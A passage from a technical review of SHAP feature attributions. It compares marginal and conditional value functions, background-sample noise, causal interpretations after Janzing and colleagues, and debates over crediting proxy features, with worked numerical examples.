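| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first feature's value alone guarantees the output, which stays at 1 whatever value the second takes. Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Only the first feature is relevant in this sense, but it receives an attribution of zero while the irrelevant one receives 0.25. Their stated tolerance, which treats outputs within 0.5 of each other as equal, would make the second feature relevant too, but the example works with any smaller tolerance. Huang and Marques-Silva had earlier reported classifiers with the same problem.

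The features in this example are independent, so the marginal and conditional values coincide and the objection applies to both.

Averaging is only part of the cause. The first feature's zero comes from adding 0.5 and −0.5, but the second feature's credit comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where switching it on before the first feature raises the output by 2. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example that needs no averaging. If the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 are changed to 0 and 2, then with (0, 0) as the only reference, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1.

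The model uses the second feature, so the dummy property still holds. SHAP divides the difference from a comparison group, and the second feature accounts for some of that difference. Relevance in the sense of Létoffé and colleagues concerns what keeps the prediction where it is. The example shows that a SHAP ranking can't be read as a list of the features that keep the prediction where it is, though many users probably read it that way. It doesn't show that SHAP has divided the difference incorrectly.

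Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. In their strictest version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The first feature receives 1 and the second 0. More generally, a feature receives zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But the attributions are never negative, and they add up to 1 instead of f(x) minus the average, so they don't show the direction or size of an effect. Computing them is also NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast in every case), even for some types of model where ordinary SHAP is fast.

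A milder version considers all possible inputs that share the features in S and sets v(S) to the proportion that leave the prediction unchanged. Existing SHAP software can estimate it if the user replaces the model's output with "same" or "different". On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, while the milder version never did. However, the trees came from a paper that had presented them as failures of ordinary SHAP, and Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that their milder version comes with no guarantee. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, which shares its main title with Merrick and Taly's paper, propose another redefinition and a more practical way to estimate it.

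### Drawing absent features together or separately

The marginal value ignores the relationship between present and absent features, but it keeps the relationships among the absent ones, because their replacement values are taken together from one real case. Older methods that draw each absent feature separately break those relationships too. People often describe both procedures as "assuming independence", although they can give different results.

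Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with f = x₁ × x₂, where both features are 0 in half of all cases and both are 1 in the other half. The input being explained is (1, 1), and its output is 1. If the absent features come from the same case, the average output with no features present is 0.5. If they come from separate draws, both equal 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25. With one feature present, v is 0.5 under either procedure. Each feature therefore receives 0.25 with joint draws and 0.375 with separate draws, and the total to be explained rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

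The procedures give the same result for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, because the model's average output depends only on each feature's own distribution. They give different results when absent features are correlated and the model has interactions between them.

A third option is to draw each feature uniformly from its range, which discards even the individual distributions. In the earnings model, this moved nearly all the credit to capital gains, with an attribution of −0.79. More than 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, including the person whose prediction Merrick and Taly were explaining. A uniform draw almost never produces exactly zero, so the explanation compared this person almost entirely with people who had capital gains, who are rare in the data.

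### Common values receive little credit

The linear formula also explains the unequal attributions in the symmetry dispute described earlier. In the model X₁ + X₂, the background means are 1 + p and 1 + q, so the attributions at the input (2, 2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. Janzing and colleagues defend this result and add that a feature whose value equals its mean contributes nothing to the output's deviation from the average.

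Sundararajan and Najmi regard the loss of symmetry as a flaw, but accept that symmetry returns if the background distribution is also symmetric in the two features. The disagreement is therefore about whether a value's frequency in the background distribution should affect its attribution.

Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a removals company whose model recommends men who are good at lifting and no one else. In its data, 90% of applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. For a man who is a good lifter, the marginal value gives his sex 0.05 and his lifting 0.45, although the model requires both. If the model instead recommends every man and no women, his sex receives only 0.10, because the average recommendation is already 0.9.

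As Janzing and colleagues would argue, the small attribution is reasonable as an account of what makes this applicant unusual, since most applicants are men. But it would badly mislead someone who took it as a measure of how much the model relies on sex. For the same model, a rejected woman's sex gets an attribution of −0.9, and the man's sex gets 1 if the background contains only women. An auditor who looks at both groups, or chooses a background suited to detecting discrimination, can find the model's reliance on sex while still using averages.

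### How many background cases are enough?

Sampling background cases at random adds noise to the attributions. In the credit example, the income attribution is 2 × (1 − the sample's mean income), so its standard error is 2/√m for a sample of m applicants. With 100 applicants, about 95% of samples give an attribution between 1.6 and 2.4. With 1,000, the range is 1.88 to 2.12. The attribution to years in job is zero in every sample.

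Since the marginal attribution is an average over references, Merrick and Taly can calculate a 95% confidence interval in the usual way:

average attribution ± 1.96 × (standard deviation across references) / √m.

In the bicycle model, a sample of 100 references gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, which was too wide to establish the sign. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

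Nevertheless, 100 reference inputs is a common choice. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* that the SHAP documentation suggested this number. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, then compared the results from 100 random background sets of each size. When the size increased from 100 to 1,000, the variance of the attributions fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. Theory predicts a factor of roughly 10.

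Their overall rankings of the variables were less stable than these figures suggest. The average score rose only from 0.43 to 0.64, where 1 means that two rankings put neighbouring variables in the same order. The top and bottom quarters of the ranking were more stable than the middle, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables. The measure itself produces some of this pattern, because a variable in a middle quarter can move out in either direction, while one in the top or bottom quarter can move out in only one. The study also covers only one data set and one type of model.

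Rankings for individual predictions can be less stable. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same models and inputs, each time with 100 background cases. For a neural network trained on a large credit data set, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. On two much smaller data sets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations of confident predictions could also vary. Two explanations of one confident loan refusal had none of their top three features in common.

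The attributions themselves had moved very little. Almost no pair of runs differed, in straight-line distance between their sets of attributions, by more than the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set using random attributions. Small changes were enough to reorder features with similar scores, so a user who reads only the ranking sees much more instability than one who reads the scores. The background sample isn't responsible for all of this instability, because the software also samples coalitions, and the experiment could not fully control that source of randomness.

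K-means clustering can reduce the noise by replacing many cases with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much more closely, but on the large credit data set the resulting attributions were roughly three to eight times further from the full-data attributions than those from random samples. A cluster centre is an average of inputs, and a nonlinear model's output at an average input generally differs from its average output over those inputs. The clustered background therefore defines a different value function, so more runs will not correct the difference.

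Hentschel's selection method also removes the variation between runs, because it always picks the same cases. On images of handwritten digits, attributions varied by about 10% of their typical size between runs with different random backgrounds of 100 images, and pairs of runs shared 92% of their ten most important pixels. His method produced no variation and complete overlap, but so did using an all-black image as the background. A lack of variation therefore shows only that the background is fixed, and Hentschel notes that resampling the training data or refitting the model would still change the result.

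### When the population itself is uncertain

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. A lender may have records from one region and want to explain decisions in another, where incomes are different. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), therefore calculate a range for each attribution instead of a single number.

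They consider models with independent yes-or-no features. For each feature, the user specifies a range for the probability that it equals 1, and the method finds the lowest and highest attributions that any combination of these probabilities can produce. One of their examples is a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of its three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0), the third feature's attribution is

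φ₃ = (1/6) × p₃ × (3p₁ + 3p₂ − 4p₁p₂),

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, raising p₃ from 0.25 to 0.75 raises φ₃ from 0.08 to 0.25. The other two features each go from 0.15 to 0.19, so the third feature moves from last place to first.

If all the probabilities but one are fixed, the attribution is a linear function of the remaining one, so its largest and smallest values occur where every probability is at one end of its range. Eight features give 256 such combinations, which a computer can check easily, but the number doubles with each extra feature. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can exceed a given threshold is NP-complete even for decision trees, whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute under the same independence assumption.

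They tried the method on a decision tree trained on California housing data, with eight features converted to yes-or-no values. They estimated each probability from five random samples and set its range to one standard deviation either side of the median estimate. When each sample contained 6.4% of the data, 4 of the 20 cases they examined still had a top three that depended on the choice of probabilities. When each sample contained 12.8%, the full ranking was still uncertain for 10 of the 20.

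These ranges leave out some of the uncertainty. One standard deviation either side may not include the true probability, and Cifuentes and colleagues say there is no reason to expect the housing features to be independent. The approach is still useful for a question that Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals don't address, because they assume the references come from the right population.

### What software and recent papers use

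The marginal value is now the usual choice. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, describe it as dominant in recent work and say that the most common open-source packages use it. They also use it to construct confidence intervals for average absolute and average squared attributions across a population. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, reports that recent releases of Tree SHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, use it by default.

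The default value function does not specify which background data to use, and practice varies. Hwang and colleagues report that many SHAP tutorials use 100 rows, and Merrick and Taly noted in 2019 that the official Kernel SHAP code gave a warning if the user supplied more than that. If an AWS customer supplies no baseline, the service calculates one with K-means or a related method, K-prototypes.

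The marginal value has not replaced the conditional one everywhere. The R package shapr offers many ways to estimate conditional values, and Gnasso develops confidence intervals for importance scores that use them. He accepts that the marginal value suits questions about intervening on a model's inputs, but prefers the conditional value for finding which features carry information about the prediction.

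## Observing a feature versus setting it: the argument of Janzing and colleagues

The marginal value draws absent features from all cases, while the conditional value draws them only from cases that match the explained input on the present features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether we observe that a feature has a certain value or set it to that value. In their view, explaining a model requires setting features, so the marginal value is the right one.

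### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give an example with a single arrow, from the hours a student spends studying to her grade. Students with high grades tend to have studied longer, so a teacher can use grades to estimate study time. But giving a student a few extra points doesn't change how long she studied.

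Pearl's notation separates the two cases. E[hours | grade = 80] is the average study time among students who earned an 80. E[hours | do(grade = 80)] is the average study time if the teacher gives everyone an 80. Setting a variable deletes every arrow that points into it on the graph, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Deleting the arrow from hours to grade leaves the two unconnected, so the second average is the average study time of all students.

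Janzing and colleagues use a graph with three features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which all affect an outcome Y. A hidden variable Z affects all three features, so they are correlated even though none of them affects another. Observing that X₁ = x₁ gives information about Z, and therefore about X₂ and X₃. As a result, E[Y | X₁ = x₁] mixes the effect of X₁ with the effects of the other two. Setting X₁ deletes the arrow from Z to X₁, and the other features keep their usual distribution:

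E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = the average of E[Y | x₁, X₂, X₃] over the usual joint distribution of X₂ and X₃.

This is an instance of Pearl's back-door formula. A back-door path is a route from X₁ to Y that starts with an arrow into X₁, such as X₁ ← Z → X₂ → Y. Every back-door path in this graph passes through X₂ or X₃, so adjusting for those two features blocks them all, even if Z is unmeasured. Averaging over the values of X₂ and X₃ only in cases where X₁ = x₁ would instead give the observational quantity, E[Y | X₁ = x₁].

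For example, suppose Z is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. Each feature independently copies Z with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise, and Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃. The average of Y is 1.5. Among cases with X₁ = 1, each of the other features equals 1 with probability 0.82, so Y averages 2.64. If someone sets X₁ to 1 in every case, the other features still average 0.5 each, and Y averages 2. Setting X₁ to 1 therefore raises the average by 0.5, while observing X₁ = 1 raises it by 1.14, with the extra 0.64 coming from X₂ and X₃.

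The intervention doesn't change the correlation between X₂ and X₃. They are both 1 in 41% of cases before and after it, whereas independent draws would make them both 1 in 25% of cases. This is why the marginal value uses the values of all the absent features from the same real case.

### Three premises

The argument of Janzing and colleagues rests on three premises:

1. Explaining a model means finding out what setting an input does to its output.
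2. The model's inputs cause its output, and they are distinct from the real-world features they record.
3. Setting some inputs leaves the others at their usual joint distribution.

The first premise reflects Janzing and colleagues' purposes. They want to understand the behavior of algorithms, such as why image classifiers fail after tiny changes to a picture or why an algorithm reached a decision that someone disputes as unfair.

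For the second premise, they give each feature two nodes. For income, one is the applicant's actual income, and the other is the number in the income field of the lender's software. The two are normally equal, but someone could type in a different number, and the model would respond to what was typed. Arrows run from each real feature to its input, and from each input to the output, which is the credit score, not whether the applicant repays the loan. The real features may affect one another in any way. The only causal knowledge the analyst needs is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program.

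The third premise follows from the graph. Setting the inputs in S deletes the arrows that connect them to the real features. The absent inputs still copy their own real features, so their joint distribution stays the same. The model then computes f(x_S, X_A), and its average output is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_A)].

The right-hand side is the marginal value. In the credit example, suppose a clerk overwrites the years-in-job field with 1 for every applicant. Nobody's income changes, so the average score remains 0. Among applicants whose true value is 1, the average income is 0.5 and the average score is 1. The conditional value uses this group's average score, although changing the field to 1 has no effect on the score.

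Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal value, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, is the right quantity even when features are correlated. If they are right, Lundberg and Lee made a mistake in their definition and accidentally corrected it with the approximation. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional value, as Aas, Jullum and Løland did, and as Lundberg and colleagues did in a 2018 method for tree models.

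The argument doesn't favour the marginal value over the single-reference value, because both come from interventions. The single-reference intervention sets the absent inputs as well as the present ones. Janzing and colleagues treat the single reference as a separate case. They average because they want to explain why an output differs from the average output, which is useful for understanding outliers. The argument also doesn't determine which population should supply the "usual" distribution.

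### A feature the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two binary inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 1 in half of the cases. The input to be explained is (1, 1).

| Features present | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
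| Second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The value functions differ only when the second feature is present alone. Observing that it equals 1 implies that the first also equals 1, so the conditional value is 1. Setting it to 1 does not affect the first feature, so the marginal value stays at 1/2.

With the conditional value, each feature adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both receive 1/4. With the marginal value, the first feature adds 1/2 in either order and receives 1/2, while the second receives 0. The conditional attributions therefore violate the dummy property. They don't violate Shapley's null-player property, because adding the second feature to an empty coalition changes the conditional v. Sundararajan and Najmi had already shown that conditional attributions can credit unused features, and Janzing and colleagues add a causal explanation.

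To find the value with only the second feature present, the marginal calculation averages f(1, 1) and f(0, 1), even though the input (0, 1) never occurs. The formula in this example still gives an output for (0, 1), but a model trained on data may behave unpredictably on such an input.

In the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*, one of SHAP's authors considers the same case of two perfectly correlated features. A model that uses the first feature and a model that uses the second give identical outputs on every input that occurs. Any method that identifies the used feature by running the model must therefore try inputs that don't occur.

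### What the graph assumes

The conclusion assumes a causal model in which every input directly affects the output and no input affects another. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) states this assumption explicitly and treats marginal attributions as a special case of interventional ones. If the inputs affected one another, setting one would change others, and the marginal value would no longer equal the average output after the intervention. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) compares this causal model with one that includes causal relations among the features, and only the second requires the analyst to know those relations.

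The assumption usually holds for a program's inputs, since changing the number in one field doesn't change the number in another. It can fail when software computes some inputs from others. A lender's system might take an applicant's income and debts from a form, calculate her debt-to-income ratio and pass all three numbers to the model. Changing the income input while leaving the ratio alone would produce a combination that the system never generates. The analyst can avoid this by treating the calculation as part of the model, but then the ratio won't receive its own attribution.

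The assumption can also fail when an analyst wants to explain a classifier through concepts instead of its actual inputs. An image classifier takes in pixels, and "has a beak" is a pattern in those pixels. Other parts of the picture may be correlated with beaks and also affect the output. Unless the analyst has measured them too, they act as hidden common causes. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* criticises existing causal methods for assuming that no such hidden variables exist.

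Most later objections to the argument concern one of its premises. Researchers who defend conditional averaging generally reject the first, because they want to know what a feature reveals about the prediction, whether or not the model uses it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, rejects the second because it does not separate inputs from real-world features, so years in job can get credit for raising income. The objection that marginal averaging runs the model on impossible inputs concerns the third. Leaving the other inputs at their usual distribution can produce combinations such as an age of 12 with a driving licence.

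### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two value functions numerically, using linear models. They defined the correct attribution for each feature as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. They computed marginal attributions with the SHAP package and conditional ones with the R package shapr, then measured how far each was from the correct attribution.

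Janzing and colleagues first ran experiments on simulated data from a multivariate normal distribution. In each of 1,000 runs with three features, they drew a new covariance matrix, new coefficients and a new input to explain, but kept one coefficient at zero. They then repeated the experiment with ten features, three of which had coefficients of zero. The marginal attributions were especially precise for the features with zero coefficients, as the dummy property guarantees.

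Another experiment used the Human Activity Recognition data set, which contains 10,299 smartphone recordings described by 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues chose four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They expected the features to be correlated because the person's activity, such as walking or sitting, affects all of them. The true distribution is unknown, so they estimated the conditional value by giving more weight to recordings whose present features resembled those of the recording being explained.

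The benchmark in the experiments, coefficient × (value − mean), is the marginal attribution by definition, whether or not the features are correlated. The experiments therefore compare an estimate of the marginal attributions with their exact values, and the two can differ only through estimation error. This comparison doesn't show that the marginal value is the better choice, although Janzing and colleagues present the results as evidence that it is.

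The conditional attributions had no chance of matching this benchmark when features were correlated. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the gap for a linear model with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients and ρ is the correlation, the first feature's conditional attribution is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The benchmark is β₁x₁. The remaining term is a difference between two definitions, so better estimation can't remove it. The experiments show how much the definitions can differ on realistic data, but they can't test which one is right, because using this benchmark already assumes that one of them is. Anyone who rejects the first premise would also reject the benchmark.

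### The argument before SHAP

Most of the argument predates SHAP. In 2016, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, proposed measuring an input's influence by replacing it with random values. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that it "contains all the ideas of this work at least implicitly". The 2016 paper couldn't address the conflict between SHAP's definition and its software, since neither existed yet.

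Datta and colleagues imagine a removals company with hiring software whose inputs include each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The two are correlated, and the software approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value and finds that the number of women approved stays the same. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that the software relies on lifting ability and not on gender. The difference could matter in a discrimination case, because the company might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

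Randomising one input at a time can miss its influence. If a classifier approves only people who are both old and well paid, changing either feature alone makes no difference to someone who is young and poorly paid. With a classifier trained on census data, more than half of the 19,537 people examined had no single input that influenced their result. Datta and colleagues therefore randomise sets of inputs, drawing the new values from their joint distribution, and use Shapley values to divide the influence among the inputs.

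Datta and colleagues' method gives the same attributions for an individual prediction as SHAP with the marginal value. Their method starts with the person's real inputs and randomises them one at a time, while SHAP starts with random inputs and fixes them one at a time at the person's values. Randomising the inputs in one order passes through the same partly random inputs as fixing them in the reverse order, so the averages over all orders are equal.

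They also compared their measure with ordinary measures of association by training classifiers with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the predicted income class was 0.218 with gender and 0.215 without it. The influence of gender fell from 0.036 to 0. On a data set about arrests, the correlation fell from 0.265 to 0.253 and the influence from 0.135 to 0. The correlations barely changed because the classifiers could still use other features associated with gender.

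A zero attribution for gender therefore doesn't show that a classifier treats men and women alike. Datta and colleagues address this by explaining the gap between men's and women's results rather than an individual's result. They measure how randomising each input affects that gap. In their income classifier, marital status influenced the gap more than sex did. An auditor can thus still intervene on the inputs to investigate indirect discrimination, but has to explain the gap itself.

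Their framework also covers comparisons with a single reference. To explain why a classifier treated one person differently from another, they suggest replacing the first person's inputs with the second person's instead of with random values.

### From the model's output to the outside world

A correct account of what a model does can badly mislead people about the world. Zhao and Hastie cite a model of deaths from pneumonia that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Under hospital policy, these patients went straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. In a model like this, switching the asthma input from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, and a marginal attribution would correctly reflect that. But asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, and a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction would endanger them.

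Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues warn SHAP's users about this mistake in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. They describe SHAP as useful for explaining what a model is doing, but caution against assuming that it also identifies what decision-makers should change to get a different outcome.

Zhao and Hastie examine when such a reading would be justified. They start from partial dependence plots, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001 to show how a model's average output changes with one or more features. The plotted quantity is E[f(x_S, X_A)], which is also SHAP's marginal value. The back-door formula has the same form, but with the average real outcome in place of the model's output. If the model predicts that average accurately, the marginal value equals the average outcome after someone really sets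 the present features, provided that the absent features meet two conditions:

- None of the absent features is an effect, direct or indirect, of a present one.
- The absent features block every back-door path from the present features to the outcome.

The first condition matters because holding an effect fixed hides part of its cause's influence. If long service raises income, and higher income makes repayment more likely, then leaving income at its usual distribution omits that part of the benefit of long service. Checking either condition requires knowing the causal graph, which generally can't be learned from data alone.

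Zhao and Hastie consider this a fairly strong requirement even for one plot, and SHAP would need it to hold for every coalition. If years in job affects income, the first condition fails for any coalition that contains years in job but not income. Both conditions can hold for every coalition only if no feature affects another, and no hidden variable affects both a feature and the outcome except through the other features. This is the arrangement in the graph with Z. It generally holds for the inputs to a program, but is rarely plausible for a person's age, education, job and income.

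Zhao and Hastie's example of a favourable case uses house prices in 506 suburbs of Boston, with air pollution as the feature of interest. They assume that pollution doesn't affect the other features, such as the crime rate or the number of rooms, and that those features block all the back-door paths. Plots from three types of model suggest that prices hardly respond to pollution until its concentration reaches about 0.67 on the data set's scale, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or some unmeasured difference between the suburbs causes the drop, and they say that their causal assumptions are only subjective judgements.

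When one feature does affect another, a partial dependence plot can still have a narrower causal meaning. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that it shows a natural direct effect, which is how the model's output responds when someone changes one feature while the others keep their previous values. A total effect also includes the resulting changes in the other features, so calculating it requires a causal model of those changes.

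Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask only whether a feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, not how large its effect is. Their measure switches a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, keeps each case's other features as they are and averages the change in the prediction. According to their main theorem, this average is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under these conditions:

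- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- There are no unobserved variables.
- The statistical independences in the data match the causal graph exactly.
- The model reproduces the outcome's true conditional probabilities.

An analyst who knows which features come before the outcome can check the first condition, so this approach is more practical than one that requires a full causal graph. The other conditions are hard to verify. The theorem also does not account for cancellation. If a feature raises the prediction for half of the cases and lowers it equally for the other half, its average effect is zero.

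Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on data simulated from random causal graphs. With no hidden variables, their measure found close to 100% of the direct causes. It found between 69% and 86% when two to six hidden variables affected the outcome and had no cause or effect among the features. The printed formula for this score uses a union of two sets and so could never give less than 100%, but the score appears to be the share of true causes found. If so, it ignores features that the measure wrongly identifies as causes.

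They also trained two models on simulated insurance claims, where the direct causes of a claim's cost were damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Both models were 98.6% accurate. For logistic regression, the six features with the largest effects all described direct causes. For a random forest, the features ranked fourth and fifth described the severity of the accident, which was not a direct cause. Equally accurate models can therefore support different conclusions about the world, even when an analyst measures their behaviour in the same way.

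### How SHAP's authors and later researchers responded

SHAP's developers largely accepted the argument. Janzing and colleagues note that the SHAP package had already changed its method for tree models. In the GitHub discussion, the SHAP author says there are causal reasons for breaking the dependence between features, so the practice needn't rest on assuming that they are independent. He regrets leaving this point out of the final 2017 paper. Whitehouse and colleagues report that Lundberg and colleagues later adopted the marginal value because of its causal interpretation.

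SHAP's developers now write in the documentation for tree models that the "interventional" option handles dependent features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference", and they cite Janzing and colleagues. Since version 0.47, the software has used this option by default only if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it follows the branches of each tree and weights each branch by the number of training examples that took it, which doesn't give the marginal value that Janzing and colleagues recommend.

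In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, accept the argument only for some purposes. They agree that a bank explaining its own lending model should use the marginal value, and they say that most applications of explainable AI are of this kind. But a biologist who trains a model to find genes related to a drug response may care little about which of several correlated genes the model uses. They prefer the conditional value for that purpose. They therefore disagree with Janzing and colleagues about whether the first premise applies to every explanation.

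Rozenfeld goes further than Janzing and colleagues and argues that the conditional value, v, is unsound. He considers two correlated features under two possible causal graphs. If the first feature affects the second, causal versions of Shapley values give the first v({1}) − v(∅) and the second the rest. If the second affects the first, the roles are reversed. The average of the two results is exactly the conditional attribution. Rozenfeld concludes that using the conditional value amounts to treating a correlation as causation in both directions at once.

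Rozenfeld's calculation is correct for two features, but he extends the conclusion to more features without a proof. The calculation shows that reading conditional attributions as causal effects would be a mistake when the features share a hidden cause, as they do in the graph with Z. It doesn't show that people who use the conditional value have to read them that way. Rozenfeld writes that explainability is ultimately about causality, which is close to the first premise of Janzing and colleagues. But a user who only wants to know how much each feature reveals about the prediction makes no claim about what would happen if somebody changed that feature.

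## Conditional averages: credit for information the model does not read

The conditional value, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], is the model's average output over the cases that match the explained input on the present features. Someone who knew only those features should expect the model to return this value.

In the credit example, the score is 2 × income and the applicant is at (years 1, income 1). Because the correlation is 0.5, applicants with the same years in job have an average income of 0.5 and an average score of 1. This makes v({years}) = 1, while v(∅) = 0 and the two coalitions that include income have a value of 2. Years in job receives ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.5, and income receives the other 1.5. With the marginal value, years in job receives 0 and income receives 2.

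The credit for years in job depends on how long the applicant has been in her job. Another applicant with the same income but a lower years-in-job value of −1 would have the same score, but years in job would receive −0.5 and income 2.5. The credit also depends on the correlation between the two features. If the correlation were 0, the attributions would match the marginal ones, and if it were 1, the original applicant's two features would receive 1 each.

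Sundararajan and Najmi describe the calculation on a data set as a filtering procedure. It starts with the average output over all rows and takes the features in some order. For each feature, it deletes the rows whose value for that feature differs from the explained input's, recalculates the average and credits the change to that feature. The conditional attributions are the averages of these credits over all orders.

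### Attributions that do not follow the model

Sundararajan and Najmi use a small table of cases to show how these attributions can conflict with the model. Here ε is a very small probability, and the input to explain is (5, 5).

| Probability | x₁ | x₂ | f = x₂² | g = x₁ | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

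The average output of the model f is about 2.5. Knowing that either feature equals 5 is enough to identify the rare case, so v is 25 as soon as one feature is present. Each feature therefore receives 11.25, although f never uses x₁. This violates the dummy property. This also happens on real data, where conditional averaging gave non-zero attributions to the seven of ten features that the diabetes model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it doesn't use.

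Conditional attributions are linear whenever the feature list and the data stay fixed, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Sundararajan and Najmi also use the table to argue that these attributions aren't linear, but their comparison changes the feature list partway through. They treat f as a function of x₂ alone and g as a function of x₁ alone, so x₂ receives 22.5 for f and nothing for g, but only 13.25 for f + g. If both features are on the list throughout, x₂ receives 11.25 for f, 2 for g and 13.25 for f + g, as linearity requires. They also found large failures of linearity in an ensemble of two small decision trees, which can only happen if the list differs between the trees and the ensemble.

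The example does show that attributions depend on the feature list, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) raise as a separate objection in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They add an exact copy of an existing feature. Suppose the lender's file also records income in another currency, in a field that the model does not use. With the conditional value, each income field receives 0.83 and years in job falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. With the marginal value, the unused copy would receive zero and the other attributions would stay the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because one counted a sensitive feature and its copy separately.

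In a third example, the model is f = 100x₁ + x₂, whose output never falls as either feature rises, and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. The feature x₂ receives about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) but about −7.9 for (1, 1), so raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the output but lowers x₂'s attribution. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, which makes a low x₂ strong evidence of a high output. The attribution is reasonable as a measure of evidence, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether to raise or lower x₂.

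The final problem arises when no other row in the data shares any value with the input being explained. Filtering on the first feature, whichever it is, then removes every other row. That feature receives the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the rest receive nothing, so averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical. Counting nearby rows as matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on the cutoff for closeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to set.

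This last problem comes from estimating the averages by exact matching, not from how the averages are defined. In the credit example, incomes are continuous, so no two applicants may match exactly, but the average income of people with a given length of service is still well defined.

Shapley's properties still hold for v in all these examples. Years in job earns credit because it raises v from 0 to 1 when it is added first, and features with unique values receive equal shares because each adds the same amount to every coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi accept this but argue that the properties have "no natural interpretation" for a value function built from conditional averages. That seems too strong for the null-player property, which says that a feature gets no credit if learning its value never changes the expected output. This is a sensible requirement for a measure of information, although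 it doesn't concern what the model uses.

### Indirect influence

Kumar and colleagues call the disagreement over unused features the "indirect influence" debate. The question is whether a feature should receive any credit if changing it alone does not affect the output, but it is a statistical proxy for a feature that does.

The case for crediting a feature the model does not read has been traced to Adler and colleagues, who argued in 2018 that one can estimate a feature's information content by trying to predict the feature from the others. Kumar and colleagues give redlining as an example of where such credit helps. A lender's model might use an applicant's neighbourhood but not her race, and still treat racial groups very differently. Race would have a marginal attribution of zero but generally a nonzero conditional attribution, which could alert an auditor to the proxy. Merrick and Taly,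 by contrast, consider it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't affect the output.

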